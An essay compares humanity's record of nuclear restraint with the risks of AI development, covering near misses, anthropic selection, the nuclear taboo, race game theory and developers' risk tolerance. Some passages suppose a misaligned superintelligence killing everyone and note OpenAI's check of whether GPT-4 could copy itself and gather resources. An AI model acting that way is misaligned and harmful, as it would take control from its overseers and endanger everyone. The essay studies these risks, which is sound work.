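In the LessWrong post *How good is humanity at coordination?*, Buck (2020) describes two reactions to this history among people who work on catastrophic risks. Buck thinks it was "a total mess" and that humans probably can't be trusted with extremely dangerous technology. Others reason that nobody has used a nuclear weapon or set one off by accident since 1945, which is the best possible outcome, so humanity must be fairly good at this. Buck reports that the second group tends to put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at 1 to 10 percent, while people who share his reaction say something like 40 to 80 percent.

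The optimists in the post distrust dramatic stories and prefer questions that people could have bet on in 1945, such as how many nuclear weapons anyone would fire in war over the next fifty years. Buck admits he would have lost that bet, since he might have given peace a 30 percent chance. But he thinks he would have won many others, such as one on whether someone would build a doomsday machine, because he would have given various reckless acts a 30 percent chance when the optimists would have said 5 percent.

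On these invented numbers, Buck does rather well. The outcome on the main question favors someone who was certain of peace over him by a little over three to one, while each reckless act that took place favors Buck by six to one. Buck was better at predicting recklessness, but the comparison with AI depends on how often recklessness ends in catastrophe, and the optimists can say that in the nuclear case it never has.

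Shah sided with the optimists in the comments under *How good is humanity at coordination?*. He argued that the lack of really bad failures implies that some filter makes them unlikely, even if nobody knows what it is. Buck saw no particular reason why past accidents could not have been worse, but Shah thought this was because people don't know the reason. He added that if COVID turned out to be a failure of biosecurity, he would conclude that the filter was much weaker than he had thought.

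If each of ten near misses had had a 25 percent chance of ending in war, the world would have had only about a 6 percent chance of getting through all ten without war. *Nuclear war anthropics* describes someone named Julia who would have given many of the near misses about that chance, but came to doubt these estimates because the combined risk came out so high. Either the world was very lucky or the typical near miss was less dangerous than it sounds, perhaps because more people would have had to make mistakes before anyone fired.

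But an unknown filter is a poor basis for a forecast about AI, and counting near misses does not reveal how strong it is. Suppose there were ten near misses in 77 years and none led to war. If we start with no idea how dangerous a near miss is, and so treat every probability of war as equally likely, the chance that the next one leads to war is 1 in 12. At one near miss every 7.7 years, the annual risk is about 1.1 percent. Suppose the archives then reveal thirty more. Near misses are now four times as common, but each looks much less dangerous, at 1 in 42, so the annual risk rises only to about 1.2 percent. Finding more near misses should therefore change the estimate very little, unless historians can also find out how close each one came to war.

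The same event also often involved both care and luck. On October 27, 1962, a Soviet missile shot down another U-2 over Cuba, killing the pilot. Kennedy and his advisers had agreed days earlier to attack the missile site if this happened, but Kennedy showed care by deciding against it. Arkhipov also showed care by staying calm on B-59, but four submarines with nuclear torpedoes had sailed for Cuba, and it was luck that he was on the one whose captain panicked. An essay on the whole crisis, published by George Mason University, treats Kennedy's and Khrushchev's aversion to war as essential, though it calls luck "the indispensable ingredient."

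### The observation selection effect

Another reason to doubt that survival is evidence of safety is that anyone alive to look back will find no catastrophe that killed everyone, however dangerous the world is. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) argue in *Anthropic Shadow* that people who rely on observed frequencies therefore systematically underestimate the probability of catastrophes that destroy observers.

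In one of their examples, a supervolcano erupts in half of all periods, and life survives only one eruption in ten. Each period therefore has a 50 percent chance of no eruption and a 5 percent chance of an eruption that life survives. Among the periods that life survives, 5 out of 55, or 1 in 11, include an eruption. The true eruption rate is 5.5 times the rate that survivors would find in the geological record.

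Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, accepts this calculation but not the conclusion. The calculation starts from a known eruption rate and works out what survivors would see, but real survivors have to infer the rate from what they see. They also know that life has lasted a long time, which is itself evidence about the rate. Life would have about a 0.25 percent chance of lasting ten periods if eruptions happened in half of all periods, and a 43 percent chance if they happened in 1 period in 11. Long survival therefore favors the lower rate, and Thomas shows that this exactly cancels the bias. With a long enough record, survivors should believe that the true rate is close to the one they observe.

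Thomas argues that it makes no difference whether a catastrophe would have prevented the observer's existence, and gives the example of a Martian who studies Earth's history from a safe distance. The Martian could have discovered that life on Earth had ended, but she finds that it hasn't and reasonably concludes that deadly eruptions are rare. Thomas thinks a person on Earth should conclude the same, because that person has the same information about volcanoes. Whether the person could have had different evidence doesn't matter in itself. Thomas expects some of this to remain controversial, because philosophers disagree about what people can learn from being one particular observer rather than another. Still, the example makes it hard to see why survivors should disregard their evidence.

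### Whether nuclear war would leave survivors

Even if Thomas is wrong, the selection effect depends on how many people a war would kill. Hellman thinks a full-scale nuclear war would probably kill over a billion. *We've been fine before so we'll be fine again is a fallacy* cites estimates that such a war would kill around 70 percent of the world's population, including indirect deaths, but concludes that it would probably not end humanity, even with the larger arsenals of the Cold War. Shah thought a catastrophe that killed 10 percent of people was far more likely than one that killed 90 percent or more.

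The argument that nuclear war could cause human extinction relies mostly on what would follow the explosions. Smoke from burning cities could cause a nuclear winter and famine, and a broken civilization might release biological weapons or be unable to cope with the next disaster. Nobody can test the climate and farming models at full scale, so it would be hard to defend a confident claim that extinction is impossible. But famine would have to kill everyone, including people in unattacked countries that could still grow or catch some food. Nuclear war therefore seems unlikely to cause extinction, though it could plausibly cause civilization to collapse.

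*Nuclear Fine-Tuning* argues that selection matters even if a war only shrinks the population, because worlds without a war then have more people in them to observe that record. One can estimate the effect by treating oneself as a random pick from everyone left alive across the possible outcomes, though Thomas rejects this kind of reasoning. If nuclear war killed everyone, 77 years without one would not favor an annual risk of 0.1 percent over 1 percent. If it killed 70 percent of people, the record would favor the lower figure by about 1.3 to one, and if it killed a billion out of eight billion, by about 1.9 to one. Without any selection effect the ratio is two to one, so the correction is small for all but the worst wars.

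Sandberg, who helped to propose the effect, looked for signs of it in the record of near misses. If the effect were strong, that record should contain few from the years when arsenals were largest, because most near misses in those years would have led to wars that left no survivors. He told 80,000 Hours that the record shows roughly the opposite, and that the true risk is probably "not even twice as high" as the years without nuclear war suggest. Doubling his range would give 0.2 to 2 percent a year, most of which lies within the range that Hellman reached without considering selection.

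## Why nuclear states held back and whether AI developers have the same reasons

Shah suspected that some filter makes the worst nuclear failures unlikely, even if nobody knows what it is. For deliberate attacks, scholars have proposed two main candidates, fear of retaliation and a taboo against using nuclear weapons. Fear of retaliation can restrain an AI developer only if the developer would face something comparable to retaliation, and a taboo can only if people come to regard deploying a dangerous system as something no decent organization does.

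### Wars in which nobody could retaliate

Fear of retaliation can't explain why the United States dropped no more atomic bombs during the rest of its nuclear monopoly, which lasted until 1949. That period was a weak test of restraint, though, because the United States fought no major war in those years.

The historian Alex Wellerstein gives President Truman much of the credit for nuclear restraint. In his account, reviewed in *Eric Ross on Alex Wellerstein’s The Most Awful Responsibility*, Truman hardly took part in the decision to bomb Japan and believed Hiroshima was a military target rather than a city full of civilians. Nagasaki seems to have surprised him. The next day he stopped the atomic bombing and reserved any further decision for himself, citing the horror of killing so many people. Wellerstein, in *Books by Alex Wellerstein*, calls the weight of that misunderstanding the major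 reason nobody has used atomic bombs since. It may explain the restraint during Truman's presidency, but he left office in January 1953, and his successor wanted more freedom to use the bomb.

The Korean War was a harder test. *The Nuclear Taboo* (Tannenwald 1999) used declassified records to study why the United States fought it without nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union had the bomb by then but little ability to threaten the United States with it. When Chinese troops entered the war in late 1950, the American-led forces faced possible defeat. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, Truman's top military advisers, gave practical reasons against atomic bombing. The stockpile was small and might be needed in Europe, they saw few useful targets in Korea, and they thought an indecisive strike would make the bomb less frightening elsewhere.

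Officials also worried about how the world would react. A State Department officer warned that the bomb had "the status of a peculiar monster conceived by American cunning," so foreigners would judge it more harshly than conventional bombing with the same results. When Truman gave the impression at a press conference that he was considering atomic weapons, the British prime minister rushed to Washington. Truman himself also objected to using them. After the air force chief dropped the largest American conventional bomb on a dam on the Yalu River and barely scarred it, he reported that only a nuclear weapon would destroy the dam, but Truman refused to use one.

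The moral reasons for restraint are hard to separate from the military ones. Tannenwald found that officers who favored nuclear use tended to see good targets in Korea, while those who opposed it tended to see none. American forces were also poorly prepared to use nuclear weapons on the battlefield, partly because Truman had shown little enthusiasm for preparing them.

Eisenhower and his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, thought the taboo was a nuisance. In March 1953 they agreed that "the tabu" around atomic weapons "would have to be destroyed," although Dulles conceded that world opinion ruled out using them for the time being. In May the National Security Council approved a contingency plan for a major attack on China, including atomic weapons, if the peace talks broke down. A few weeks later the Chinese accepted terms. Nuclear weapons went unused in 1953 largely because China's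 decision meant nobody had to decide whether to carry out the plan, so their non-use is poor evidence of American care. Tannenwald claims only that the taboo kept leaders from using nuclear weapons casually, which gave the war time to end in another way.

Nuclear states have lost or struggled in several wars against countries without nuclear weapons. The United States accepted defeat in Vietnam, as the Soviet Union did in Afghanistan. McGeorge Bundy recalled that fear of Soviet or Chinese nuclear retaliation had very little to do with the decision not to use nuclear weapons in Vietnam, though officials did fear a wider war with China. Tannenwald thinks the taboo is a necessary part of the explanation for this restraint, but does not claim that it explains most of it.

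### How firm the taboo is

If Americans had absorbed a firm taboo against using nuclear weapons, most should reject their use even when it would save American soldiers. Sagan and Valentino (2017) tested this in *Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran* with a survey experiment on a representative sample of Americans. According to Stanford News' *Public opinion unlikely to curb a U.S. president’s use of nuclear weapons* (2017), respondents read a news story in which Iran attacks an American warship and Congress declares war. The president can either send troops to Tehran, where many Americans would die, or drop a nuclear weapon on an Iranian city to try to end the war.

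Sagan and Valentino report in *Does the Noncombatant Immunity Norm Have Stopping Power?* that 56 percent of respondents preferred a nuclear strike that would kill 100,000 Iranian civilians to an invasion that would kill 20,000 American soldiers. When the nuclear strike would kill 2 million civilians, about 60 percent still approved. In a separate group, 67 percent preferred a conventional air strike that would also kill 100,000 people to the invasion. Making the strike nuclear therefore reduced support by about 11 percentage points, which suggests some aversion to nuclear weapons but hardly a taboo.

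These were hypothetical choices, and later experiments qualify the result. *Nuclear Shibboleths* (Goddard and Larkin, 2025) describes a repeat of an experiment by Press, Sagan and Valentino about a nuclear strike on al-Qaeda. The repeat found that norms against targeting civilians do constrain American opinion significantly. Sagan and Valentino later showed people competing arguments for and against nuclear use. The most durable argument against it was that an American strike would encourage others to use nuclear weapons later, according to *Ten Years of Collaboration and a New Approach to Nuclear Public Opinion*, published by CISAC, Sagan's research center at Stanford. Moral and legal arguments had much smaller effects. The argument that worked best was closer to deterrence than to taboo, because it appeals to fear of a future attack.

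The public doesn't order nuclear strikes, however. Logan's *Elite–Public Gaps on Nuclear Weapons* (2025) found that American military officers and strategists were significantly more reluctant to support nuclear use than the public was. Members of the public who knew or cared more about nuclear weapons were also less willing to use them. But public opinion can influence officials. In an experiment reported in Peace Research Center Prague's *Does public opinion shape elite preferences on nuclear weapon use?* (2025), British parliamentarians and British and American government employees were more willing to endorse a nuclear first strike on a country without nuclear weapons if they read that the public supported it.

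So the people who would make the decision do seem to feel moral restraint, but it depends partly on circumstances and is mixed with worry about consequences. AI has no clear counterpart to it yet. Tannenwald tracks the taboo by asking who had to justify their position. In 1945, anyone with doubts about the bomb had to argue against using it, but over the following years those who wanted to use it increasingly had to argue for it. Companies release new AI models as ordinary products, and a misaligned one may not look different from the others, so the person who wants to delay a release usually has to make the case. A taboo could still form, but the nuclear one began to form only after the bombing of Hiroshima, though within five years of it.

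### Shah's three conditions for mutual assured destruction

Without a taboo, the developer version has to rely more heavily on fear. Shah and a reader argued in 2019 about whether the fear behind MAD has a counterpart in AI accidents. Shah proposed three conditions for MAD, which he admitted he had just made up:

1. Two or more actors compete with each other.
2. If one actor deploys a technology and the other does not, the technology destroys the second actor and leaves the first as it was.
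3. If both deploy it, it destroys both.

Shah argued that the second condition fails for AI accidents, because a misaligned system would also destroy whoever deployed it.

The reader thought that this difference had little to do with why MAD works, which is that fear of shared destruction holds everyone back. The United States does not attack Russia because Russia would destroy it in return, and an AI company would not release a misaligned superintelligence because the superintelligence would destroy the company. The reader accepted that one-sided advantage mattered at the start, when the first country with a bomb could use it safely, but thought this was about the race to build the bomb and not about MAD.

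Shah replied that nobody races without a one-sided advantage. He imagined a world in which AI systems were useless and threatened to kill everyone. Everyone would share the destruction there too, but nobody would build the systems.

The two largely agreed by the end. They accepted that the race to build the bomb is little or no evidence of a coming race to build dangerous AI, because the first state with a bomb gained from it and the first developer of a misaligned system would not. If a race started anyway, the history of mutually assured destruction might become relevant. The reader added that this could make work on preventing a race more valuable.

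But this agreement is about systems that are misaligned, and a developer may not know whether its system is. An aligned superintelligence might give its owner a decisive advantage over every rival, which comes close to satisfying Shah's second condition. A developer who can't tell whether its system is aligned faces a gamble between victory and shared ruin, and people may race to take that gamble even if they would not race toward certain ruin.

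Goddard and Larkin complain that scholars often fail to separate the harm retaliation would do from the credibility of the threat. An AI catastrophe could do as much harm as any nuclear war, and nobody would have to carry out a threat. For that prospect to restrain developers, the claim that the system is dangerous has to be credible. Cold War leaders did not need a theory to believe that the other side's missiles would explode, but an AI developer has to be persuaded that a system which seems to work well might kill everyone.

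### Building a weapon and firing it

A state can own nuclear weapons for decades without firing one. In 2026 the commentator Hunter Ash, who rejects most concern about AI safety, argued that if the people who worry about superintelligence are right, building one would be the same act as "firing" it. A misaligned superintelligence might do harm as soon as it runs, perhaps while its developers are still testing it.

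Ash concluded that deterrence cannot work with superintelligence. A nuclear state that holds its fire can still respond later, but a country that refrains from building superintelligence has nothing to respond with if its rival secretly builds one, and by then it would be too late to start.

If the dangerous step in AI is building the system, decisions to build nuclear weapons are a closer parallel than decisions to use them. Since 1945, leaders have had decades to reconsider using weapons they had already built, and each decision not to fire left them free to decide again the next day. The superpowers showed little restraint in building, accumulating more than 30,000 strategic weapons between them. Sweden, Switzerland and Australia showed more, since they once assumed that they would acquire nuclear weapons but did not. Their restraint helped even though other countries went ahead, whereas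 a single developer may be enough to cause an AI catastrophe.

AI developers can also hold back, because training a system, testing it behind barriers and releasing it to the public are separate steps, and a developer can stop after any of them. But developers usually have to run a system to find out how it behaves, so stopping before release prevents a disaster only if the barriers hold during testing.

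### A race with three outcomes

Another participant in the 2019 discussions compared the AI race to a race for an atomic bomb that would ignite the atmosphere and destroy the world if anyone built it incorrectly. For each developer, such a race has three possible outcomes:

- A: someone builds the technology incorrectly, and everyone suffers a disaster.
- B: the rival succeeds.
- C: the developer succeeds.

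Most developers would presumably prefer C to B and B to A, though a cynical one might prefer a disaster to the rival's success. If taking a little more risk makes development a little faster, each side is tempted to accept slightly more risk than the other, and both would end up abandoning caution. The participant likened this to a dollar auction, in which people bid for a dollar and the runner-up also has to pay, so the top two bidders keep raising their bids to avoid losing what they have already offered.

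A reply challenged this with an example. Suppose a developer has raised its risk of disaster to 99 percent and its rival, slightly ahead, has raised its own to 98 percent. If the developer commits to dropping out, the rival no longer needs to hurry and can cut its risk to about 1 percent. There is then a 99 percent chance that the rival deploys safely and a 1 percent chance of disaster. If the developer instead raced and deployed first, it would have a 1 percent chance of deploying safely and a 99 percent chance of disaster.

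If, for example, A is worth 0, B 50 and C 100, then dropping out is worth 49.5 and winning the race is worth 1. Racing would be better only if C were worth more than 99 times as much as B. For a cynic who ranks B below A, though, dropping out has negative value and racing still makes sense.

The first participant conceded that developers, unlike bidders in a dollar auction, can back down. But this makes the race something like a game of chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other, each hoping the other will swerve. Both developers want to avoid A, but each would rather have the other drop out. A developer might therefore try to look too reckless to give way, and both might wait too long to back down.

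The example also assumes that each side knows how much risk the other is running, and that one side will slow down once the other drops out. The remaining side might not slow down if a third developer is close behind. The reply cited OpenAI's charter, in which the company promises to stop competing with a safety-conscious project that comes close to building AGI first, and to help it. This commits OpenAI in advance to dropping out, but the commitment works only if the company is willing to recognize a competitor as safe.

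### The "suicide region"

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, presents a formal model in which waiting gives a developer no protection. Two players compete to deploy AGI. The leader deploys first, pays an investment cost *I*, and has a probability *π* that the system is aligned. An aligned system is worth *V*, of which the follower gets a share *S*. A misaligned system costs each player *D*. The expected payoffs are:

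- Leader: (1 − *S*)*πV* − (1 − *π*)*D* − *I*
- Follower: *SπV* − (1 − *π*)*D*

Tan contrasts this with a nuclear standoff, in which *π* is the chance that a first strike destroys the enemy's arsenal before the enemy can retaliate. A state that waits keeps the peace, which Tan values at about zero. So striking is worthwhile only if *πV* − (1 − *π*)*D* − *I* is above zero, which means *V* must be greater than [*I* + (1 − *π*)*D*]/*π*. Greater damage raises this threshold because a state can avoid the damage by not striking. Hiding or hardening the enemy's missiles also raises it, by lowering *π*.

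In the AI race, the follower also suffers if the leader's system is misaligned, so the expected damage (1 − *π*)*D* appears in both payoffs and cancels out when a player compares leading with following. Leading is better whenever *V* is greater than *I*/[(1 − 2*S*)*π*], however large *D* is. Waiting does not protect a player because the rival then deploys, with the same chance of disaster.

The following example uses invented numbers: an 80 percent chance of success, an investment of 10, a prize of 100 that goes entirely to the winner, and damage of 500.

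| | Nuclear first strike | Deploying AGI |
|---|---|---|
| Expected payoff from acting | −30 | −30 |
| Expected payoff from waiting | 0 | −100 |
| Prize needed to make acting better | 137.5 | 12.5 |
| Prize needed if damage doubles to 1,000 | 262.5 | 12.5 |

The nuclear state and the AI developer both expect to lose by acting, but the state waits and the developer deploys. Tan uses the term "suicide region" for the range of prizes at which a player deploys despite an expected loss. In this example the region runs from 12.5 to 137.5, and doubling the damage extends it to 262.5. The extra damage doesn't make anyone deploy sooner, but more of the deployments that would have happened anyway now carry an expected loss. Tan's stated condition for the region to exist does not follow from the model's own thresholds. However, when the winner takes everything, those thresholds do imply such a region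 whenever disaster is possible and costly.

For simplicity, Tan assumes that the two players are identical, care only about average payoffs, and would suffer equally from a disaster. Tan also assumes that the follower gets almost nothing from a success, and that safety improves only with research time, following *π* = 1 − *e*^(−*λτ*), where *τ* is the time spent and *λ* the rate of learning. Tan argues that adding more players would not change the main result, and leaves the case of unequal damage to later work.

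The most important assumption is that the race is already under way, so each player takes for granted that the rival will deploy if it doesn't. If the rival would instead deploy with probability *r*, waiting in the example is worth −100*r*, and a player should wait if *r* is below 30 percent. The size of the disaster also matters again. If *r* is 50 percent, deploying is worth −30 and waiting −50, so the player deploys. If the damage doubles, the figures become −130 and −100, so the player waits. The damage cancels out only when the rival is certain to deploy and is as likely as the player to cause a disaster.

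This is also why Tan's model gives a different answer from the exchange about 99 and 98 percent. In that exchange, a developer that drops out gives its rival time to become much safer, whereas in Tan's model the rival deploys at once and is no safer than the developer would have been.

Tan notes that Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in a 2025 RAND report, reached a more hopeful result by modeling the choice players make before a race begins. In their model, mutual restraint can be stable if the expected harm from misalignment exceeds the advantage of moving first. In the example above, the chance of disaster is only 20 percent, yet a player who trusts the rival to wait still does better by waiting. This contradicts Ash's claim that deterrence fails unless the chance of disaster is well above 50 percent. Ash's figure would be about right if a disaster were only as bad as victory is good.

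Trust therefore matters a lot, and Tan accepts that monitoring could supply some. A leader that knows its rival is years from deployment has time to be careful. But as the rival gets closer, the same information could set off a rush to deploy, so Tan suggests combining monitoring with an agreement to share the benefits. If each side received half regardless of who deployed first, deploying first would bring no extra benefit, only the investment cost.

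The outlook is worse if each player believes it is safer than the other. Suppose a player in the example gives itself an 80 percent chance of success and its rival only 70 percent. By its own estimate, deploying first lowers the expected damage to itself by 50, which exceeds the investment of 10. It would therefore deploy even if the prize were worthless, just to keep the rival from going first. In this case, greater potential damage does make it more eager to deploy. Tan calls this the "saviour premium" and sees it in the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, who have all justified their speed partly by pointing to their competitors' faults.

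### Developers would die too

Tan's players race even though they know the odds. *Making Sense of the Death Race*, part of the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, addresses the same puzzle of why anyone who wants to live would build superintelligence if it would kill everyone. It describes the game-theoretic answer as partly true. An engineer may think that the world will probably end whether or not they take the job, and that the job pays very well until then. Musk has said that he held back from AI for years, then realized that it was coming anyway and that "you can either be a spectator or a participant."

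But Yudkowsky and Soares think that explanations of this kind are overdone, and that ordinary self-deception and error matter more. Max Valier, an Austrian rocket pioneer, died in 1930 when one of his experimental engines exploded. Thomas Midgley, the chemist behind leaded gasoline, gave himself lead poisoning with the substance he insisted was safe. These cases show that inventors can be careless with their own lives. But they are hand-picked, and fear of injury must have kept many other inventors alive, so it is hard to infer how often that fear fails to protect people.

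Their stronger point is that the people who really understood the threat did not start AI companies, and that those who did had found some way to convince themselves that everything would be fine. There was no similar selection with nuclear weapons, since nobody became president of the United States by being confident that a nuclear war would go well. But several heads of AI companies have said publicly that AI might kill everyone, so they can't have missed the danger. Perhaps founders accept that AI is dangerous in general but expect their own company to avoid the danger, which is the belief behind Tan's saviour premium.

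A developer in that position has good reason to want to survive and may be sincere about safety. The shared danger gives it a reason to prevent other companies from deploying a misaligned system, but little reason to stop its own work. Leaders facing nuclear retaliation had little reason for this kind of optimism, because being better at launching missiles would not protect them unless they could destroy the enemy's forces in a single strike.

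### The premises of 2019

In 2019, Shah gave three reasons to think that AI would not lead to a race like the one for the bomb. AI researchers had a strong norm of openness. OpenAI and DeepMind were not adversaries as the United States and Germany had been. And governments were "staying a mile away from AGI," interested only in narrower applications. A critic replied that this described the present, and that governments would inevitably get involved for national security reasons once AGI came close. Shah weakly expected these conditions to last for 20 years or until AGI arrived, whichever came first, except perhaps openness, which he thought might already be declining.

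The critic was right about governments. By February 2025 the American Secretary of Energy was calling the AI race a second Manhattan Project, and Tan treats the race as mainly between the United States and China. Developers have also become less open. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, it withheld the model's size and training method, citing competition as one reason. According to Tan, secrecy makes a race more dangerous because developers have more reason to hurry when they don't know how close their rivals are.

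Relations between the companies are harder to judge. They are commercial rivals, but none expects another to bomb it, so comparing them to wartime Germany would still be absurd. However, Musk launched xAI to counter what he saw as the failings of OpenAI and Google, and Tan points out that several OpenAI safety researchers resigned in 2024 because they were concerned that commercial deadlines were taking priority over safety.

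Shah and the reader agreed that the nuclear race was little evidence of an AI race. That may have been a fair inference in 2019, but there is now direct evidence that governments and companies see themselves as racing. Shah's argument that nobody gains by being first to deploy a misaligned system still holds. This can restrain a developer that suspects its system is misaligned, but a race gives developers less time to find out whether their systems are misaligned.

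## Certain catastrophe and a small chance of catastrophe

A leader who orders a full nuclear strike on a well-armed rival can expect a catastrophe. An AI developer who releases a powerful system expects a useful product but runs some risk of catastrophe. Someone who dreaded both disasters equally could still refuse to launch the missiles and agree to release the system.

### What leaders expected from a nuclear war

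In the 1950s and early 1960s, a secret subcommittee of the National Security Council prepared unusually explicit annual forecasts for American presidents of what a nuclear war would do. According to the National Security Archive's *Studies by Once Top Secret Government Entity Portrayed Terrible Costs* (2014), the report that Kennedy heard in July 1961 estimated that a Soviet surprise attack would kill 48 to 71 million Americans. Kennedy said to his secretary of state, Dean Rusk, "And we call ourselves the human race," possibly after this briefing.

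The consequences for the United States of striking first were less clear. An American study from December 1960, described in the Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note*, found that even then, attacking Soviet weapons could not be relied on to prevent unacceptable damage. The subcommittee's 1962 report still judged that the balance after a war would favor the United States, although millions would die on both sides. Bernstein (2012), in *Reconsidering the Perilous Cuban Missile Crisis 50 Years Later*, counts about 177 American intercontinental missiles that October against perhaps 20 to 44 Soviet ones, and thinks the United States was close to being able to disarm its rival. But Kennedy said in December, in the National Security Archive's *Meeting on the Defense Budget*, that a first strike would bring "an inordinate amount of damage." The 1963 report found no advantage in striking first,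 and Kennedy concluded that the two sides had reached a stalemate.

"Certain catastrophe" is a slight simplification, but not misleading. Bernstein estimates that the Soviet Union could have fired about 250 nuclear weapons at the United States in its first salvo. If an American strike had destroyed nine-tenths of them, about 25 would have remained.

### Two buttons

Suppose one person can press a button or leave it alone. Pressing it causes a catastrophe with probability *p*, at a cost of *L*, and otherwise brings a gain of *G*. Leaving it alone changes nothing. Someone who goes by average outcomes will press if

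(1 − *p*)*G* > *pL*

which is true whenever *p* is below *G*/(*G* + *L*). If *L* = 9*G*, the limit is 10 percent. When catastrophe is certain, pressing costs 9*G* and gains nothing, so the person refuses. When the chance is 5 percent, pressing is worth 0.95*G* − 0.45*G*, or half of *G*, so the person presses. The person's values are the same both times, so refusing the first button does not predict refusing the second.

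A refusal does reveal something about how bad the person thinks the catastrophe would be, but how much it reveals depends on the probability:

| Chance of catastrophe the person refuses | What the refusal shows |
|---|---|
| 100% | The catastrophe is unwelcome |
| 50% | It is at least as bad as the gain is good |
| 10% | At least 9 times as bad |
| 5% | At least 19 times as bad |
| 1% | At least 99 times as bad |
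| 0.1% | At least 999 times as bad |

Leaders who refused to start a war that was certain to be catastrophic showed only that they did not want a catastrophe. Predicting that a developer will refuse a 5 percent risk of one requires knowing that the developer thinks the catastrophe at least 19 times as bad as success would be good. Many people would say that human extinction is far worse than that, so they should refuse the 5 percent risk too. The calculation therefore leaves open whether developers will take the risk, but evidence that they will refuse has to come from something other than nuclear restraint. The calculation also assumes that refusing is safe, which is not true in a race against a rival who would take the risk anyway.

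### The taxi and the bridge

People refuse small chances of disaster when they have little to gain. In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, the mathematician Häggström (2025) imagines a passenger in a taxi with two close family members. A canal bridge has begun to lift, and the driver offers to jump the gap. Any sane passenger would decline, because the jump would save only five minutes and carry a 1 percent chance of a crash that kills everyone in the car.

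Häggström compares the driver to Sam Altman deciding whether to release GPT-5, which was OpenAI's next model when Häggström was writing. He notes three differences. Nobody has a reliable estimate of the probability that a new AI model will cause a catastrophe. The possible gain and the possible loss are both vastly greater than in the taxi case. The driver asks his passengers for permission, while Altman has asked few or none of the world's eight billion people. Häggström thinks all three differences give Altman a stronger duty of restraint than the driver has.

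That is debatable when it comes to the size of the stakes. The taxi passenger's decision is easy because five minutes are worth so little. For someone with 40 years left to live, a one-in-a-million chance of death shortens life by 21 minutes on average, so the jump would be a bad bet even at a risk thousands of times smaller than the driver proposes. Advanced AI might cure diseases or make whole countries rich, so these benefits have to be weighed against the harm. Häggström believes the harm is greater by many orders of magnitude.

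Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist, would accept more risk. Häggström reports that Aaronson proposed the term "Faust parameter" for the highest chance of extinction from AI that a person would accept, and gave his own as 2 percent. Aaronson argued that other dangers threaten humanity anyway and that AI might save it from them. By the two-button formula, someone with a 2 percent limit considers extinction 49 times as bad as success would be good.

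Häggström doesn't say exactly how small a chance of catastrophe he would accept. He would ignore a chance of 10⁻³⁰, which is smaller than the chance of setting off a global catastrophe by crossing a street. At one in a million he hesitates. That risk to eight billion people amounts to 8,000 deaths on average, but he is wary of multiplying tiny probabilities by enormous losses, because decision theorists have never agreed on when this is legitimate. He thinks current AI development is nowhere near these difficult cases, since he judges the risk to be well into double-digit percentages. His argument depends mostly on that judgment, which many people would dispute. He answers that developers should have to show convincingly that the risk is small before they release a system.

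His conclusion is about what developers ought to do. The taxi example is discouraging about what they will do, because the driver, who would also die in a crash, proposed the jump. The heads of AI companies also know the danger. Häggström notes that Altman has described the worst case as "lights out for all of us", and that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, put the risk at 10 to 25 percent in 2023. Amodei's figure is not for a single release, and he may believe that his company makes the outcome safer. Still, he builds these systems while believing that the risk is substantial, and this is better evidence of how developers treat a possible catastrophe than any president's refusal to start a certain one.

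OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 gives a smaller example of people going ahead when a danger seemed unlikely but had not been ruled out. It concluded that the model was "probably not yet capable" of copying itself and gathering resources on its own, and added that the risks needed further research. OpenAI released the model, much as the builders of the first atomic bomb tested it while a slight doubt remained about whether it would ignite the atmosphere. Neither decision led to disaster, and both may have been reasonable.

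### Small risks add up

Leaders could repeatedly refuse to launch a nuclear strike without adding to the danger, but developers keep releasing new systems, and the risk accumulates. If each release carries a 1 percent risk of catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe in 50 releases is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 39 percent. In the example with a 5 percent risk per press, the person would more likely than not have caused the catastrophe by the fourteenth press. Each press looks like a good bet on its own, but a catastrophe also ends the gains from every later press, so the true loss is greater than 9*G*.

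Häggström gives a similar warning about Aaronson's 2 percent, which was a limit for AI development as a whole. If Altman accepted that risk for GPT-5, he could accept it again for GPT-6 and GPT-7, and other companies could do the same for their own models. After 35 releases at 2 percent each, humanity would more likely than not be extinct. To keep the total risk within 2 percent over 50 releases, each could carry a risk of only about 0.04 percent, or 1 in 2,500.

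These sums assume that each release carries a separate risk. If the only risk were a 1 percent chance that all 50 systems shared a fatal flaw, and the first release would expose it, then surviving that release would show that the rest were safe, and the total would stay at 1 percent. Some of the risk is probably shared, because companies reuse their methods. But each new system can do things that earlier ones could not, so a safe release is only partial evidence that the next will be safe. The total for 50 releases probably lies between 1 and 39 percent.

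### A small share of the loss

As a reader argued to Shah online, a developer would suffer only part of the loss from a catastrophe, unlike the person with the buttons, who suffers all of it. If an AI system killed everyone, its makers would lose their own lives and the people they love, but nearly all of the eight billion dead would be strangers to them. Even China and India would each suffer less than half of the harm to people now alive, and most countries would suffer less than 1 percent. If future generations count as well, everyone alive today would together bear only a small part of the loss. So decision-makers who mainly look after themselves or their own countries will take some care to avoid extinction, but far less than they should.

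Suppose that a catastrophe would be 99 times as bad for the world as success would be good. The world should then accept a risk of at most 1 percent. A developer that receives a tenth of the gain and counts only a hundredth of the loss would accept up to about 9 percent, because its share of the gain is larger than the share of the loss it counts. If it also received only a hundredth of the gain, its limit would also be 1 percent.

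Customers receive much of the benefit of AI, which reduces this mismatch. But a developer can lose only their own life, however many others die, and people will risk their lives for a large enough reward. Two of the 135 space shuttle flights killed everyone on board, a rate of about 1.5 percent, and NASA never lacked volunteers. An astronaut can reasonably accept that risk when it falls only on the crew, but someone whose decision endangered everyone else would be reckless to accept it.

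Nuclear leaders also would have borne only a fraction of the harm they could cause. Bernstein found no sign that anyone at the top of the American government explicitly asked in October 1962 what right they had to risk the lives of other peoples. But when catastrophe is certain, even a small share of the loss is enough to deter a leader. A president who cared only about Americans would still refuse to start a war that killed 50 million of them. The developer in the example, who counts a hundredth of the loss, would refuse a certain catastrophe but accept a 5 percent chance of one.

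Shah agreed that people would pay far less attention to extinction than they should, and said this was why he worked on AI alignment. But he added that a risk can be much higher than it should be without being high in absolute terms. An altruist would want the risk of extinction to be very low, certainly below 1 percent, and Shah described his estimate of 10 percent as orders of magnitude above the ideal.

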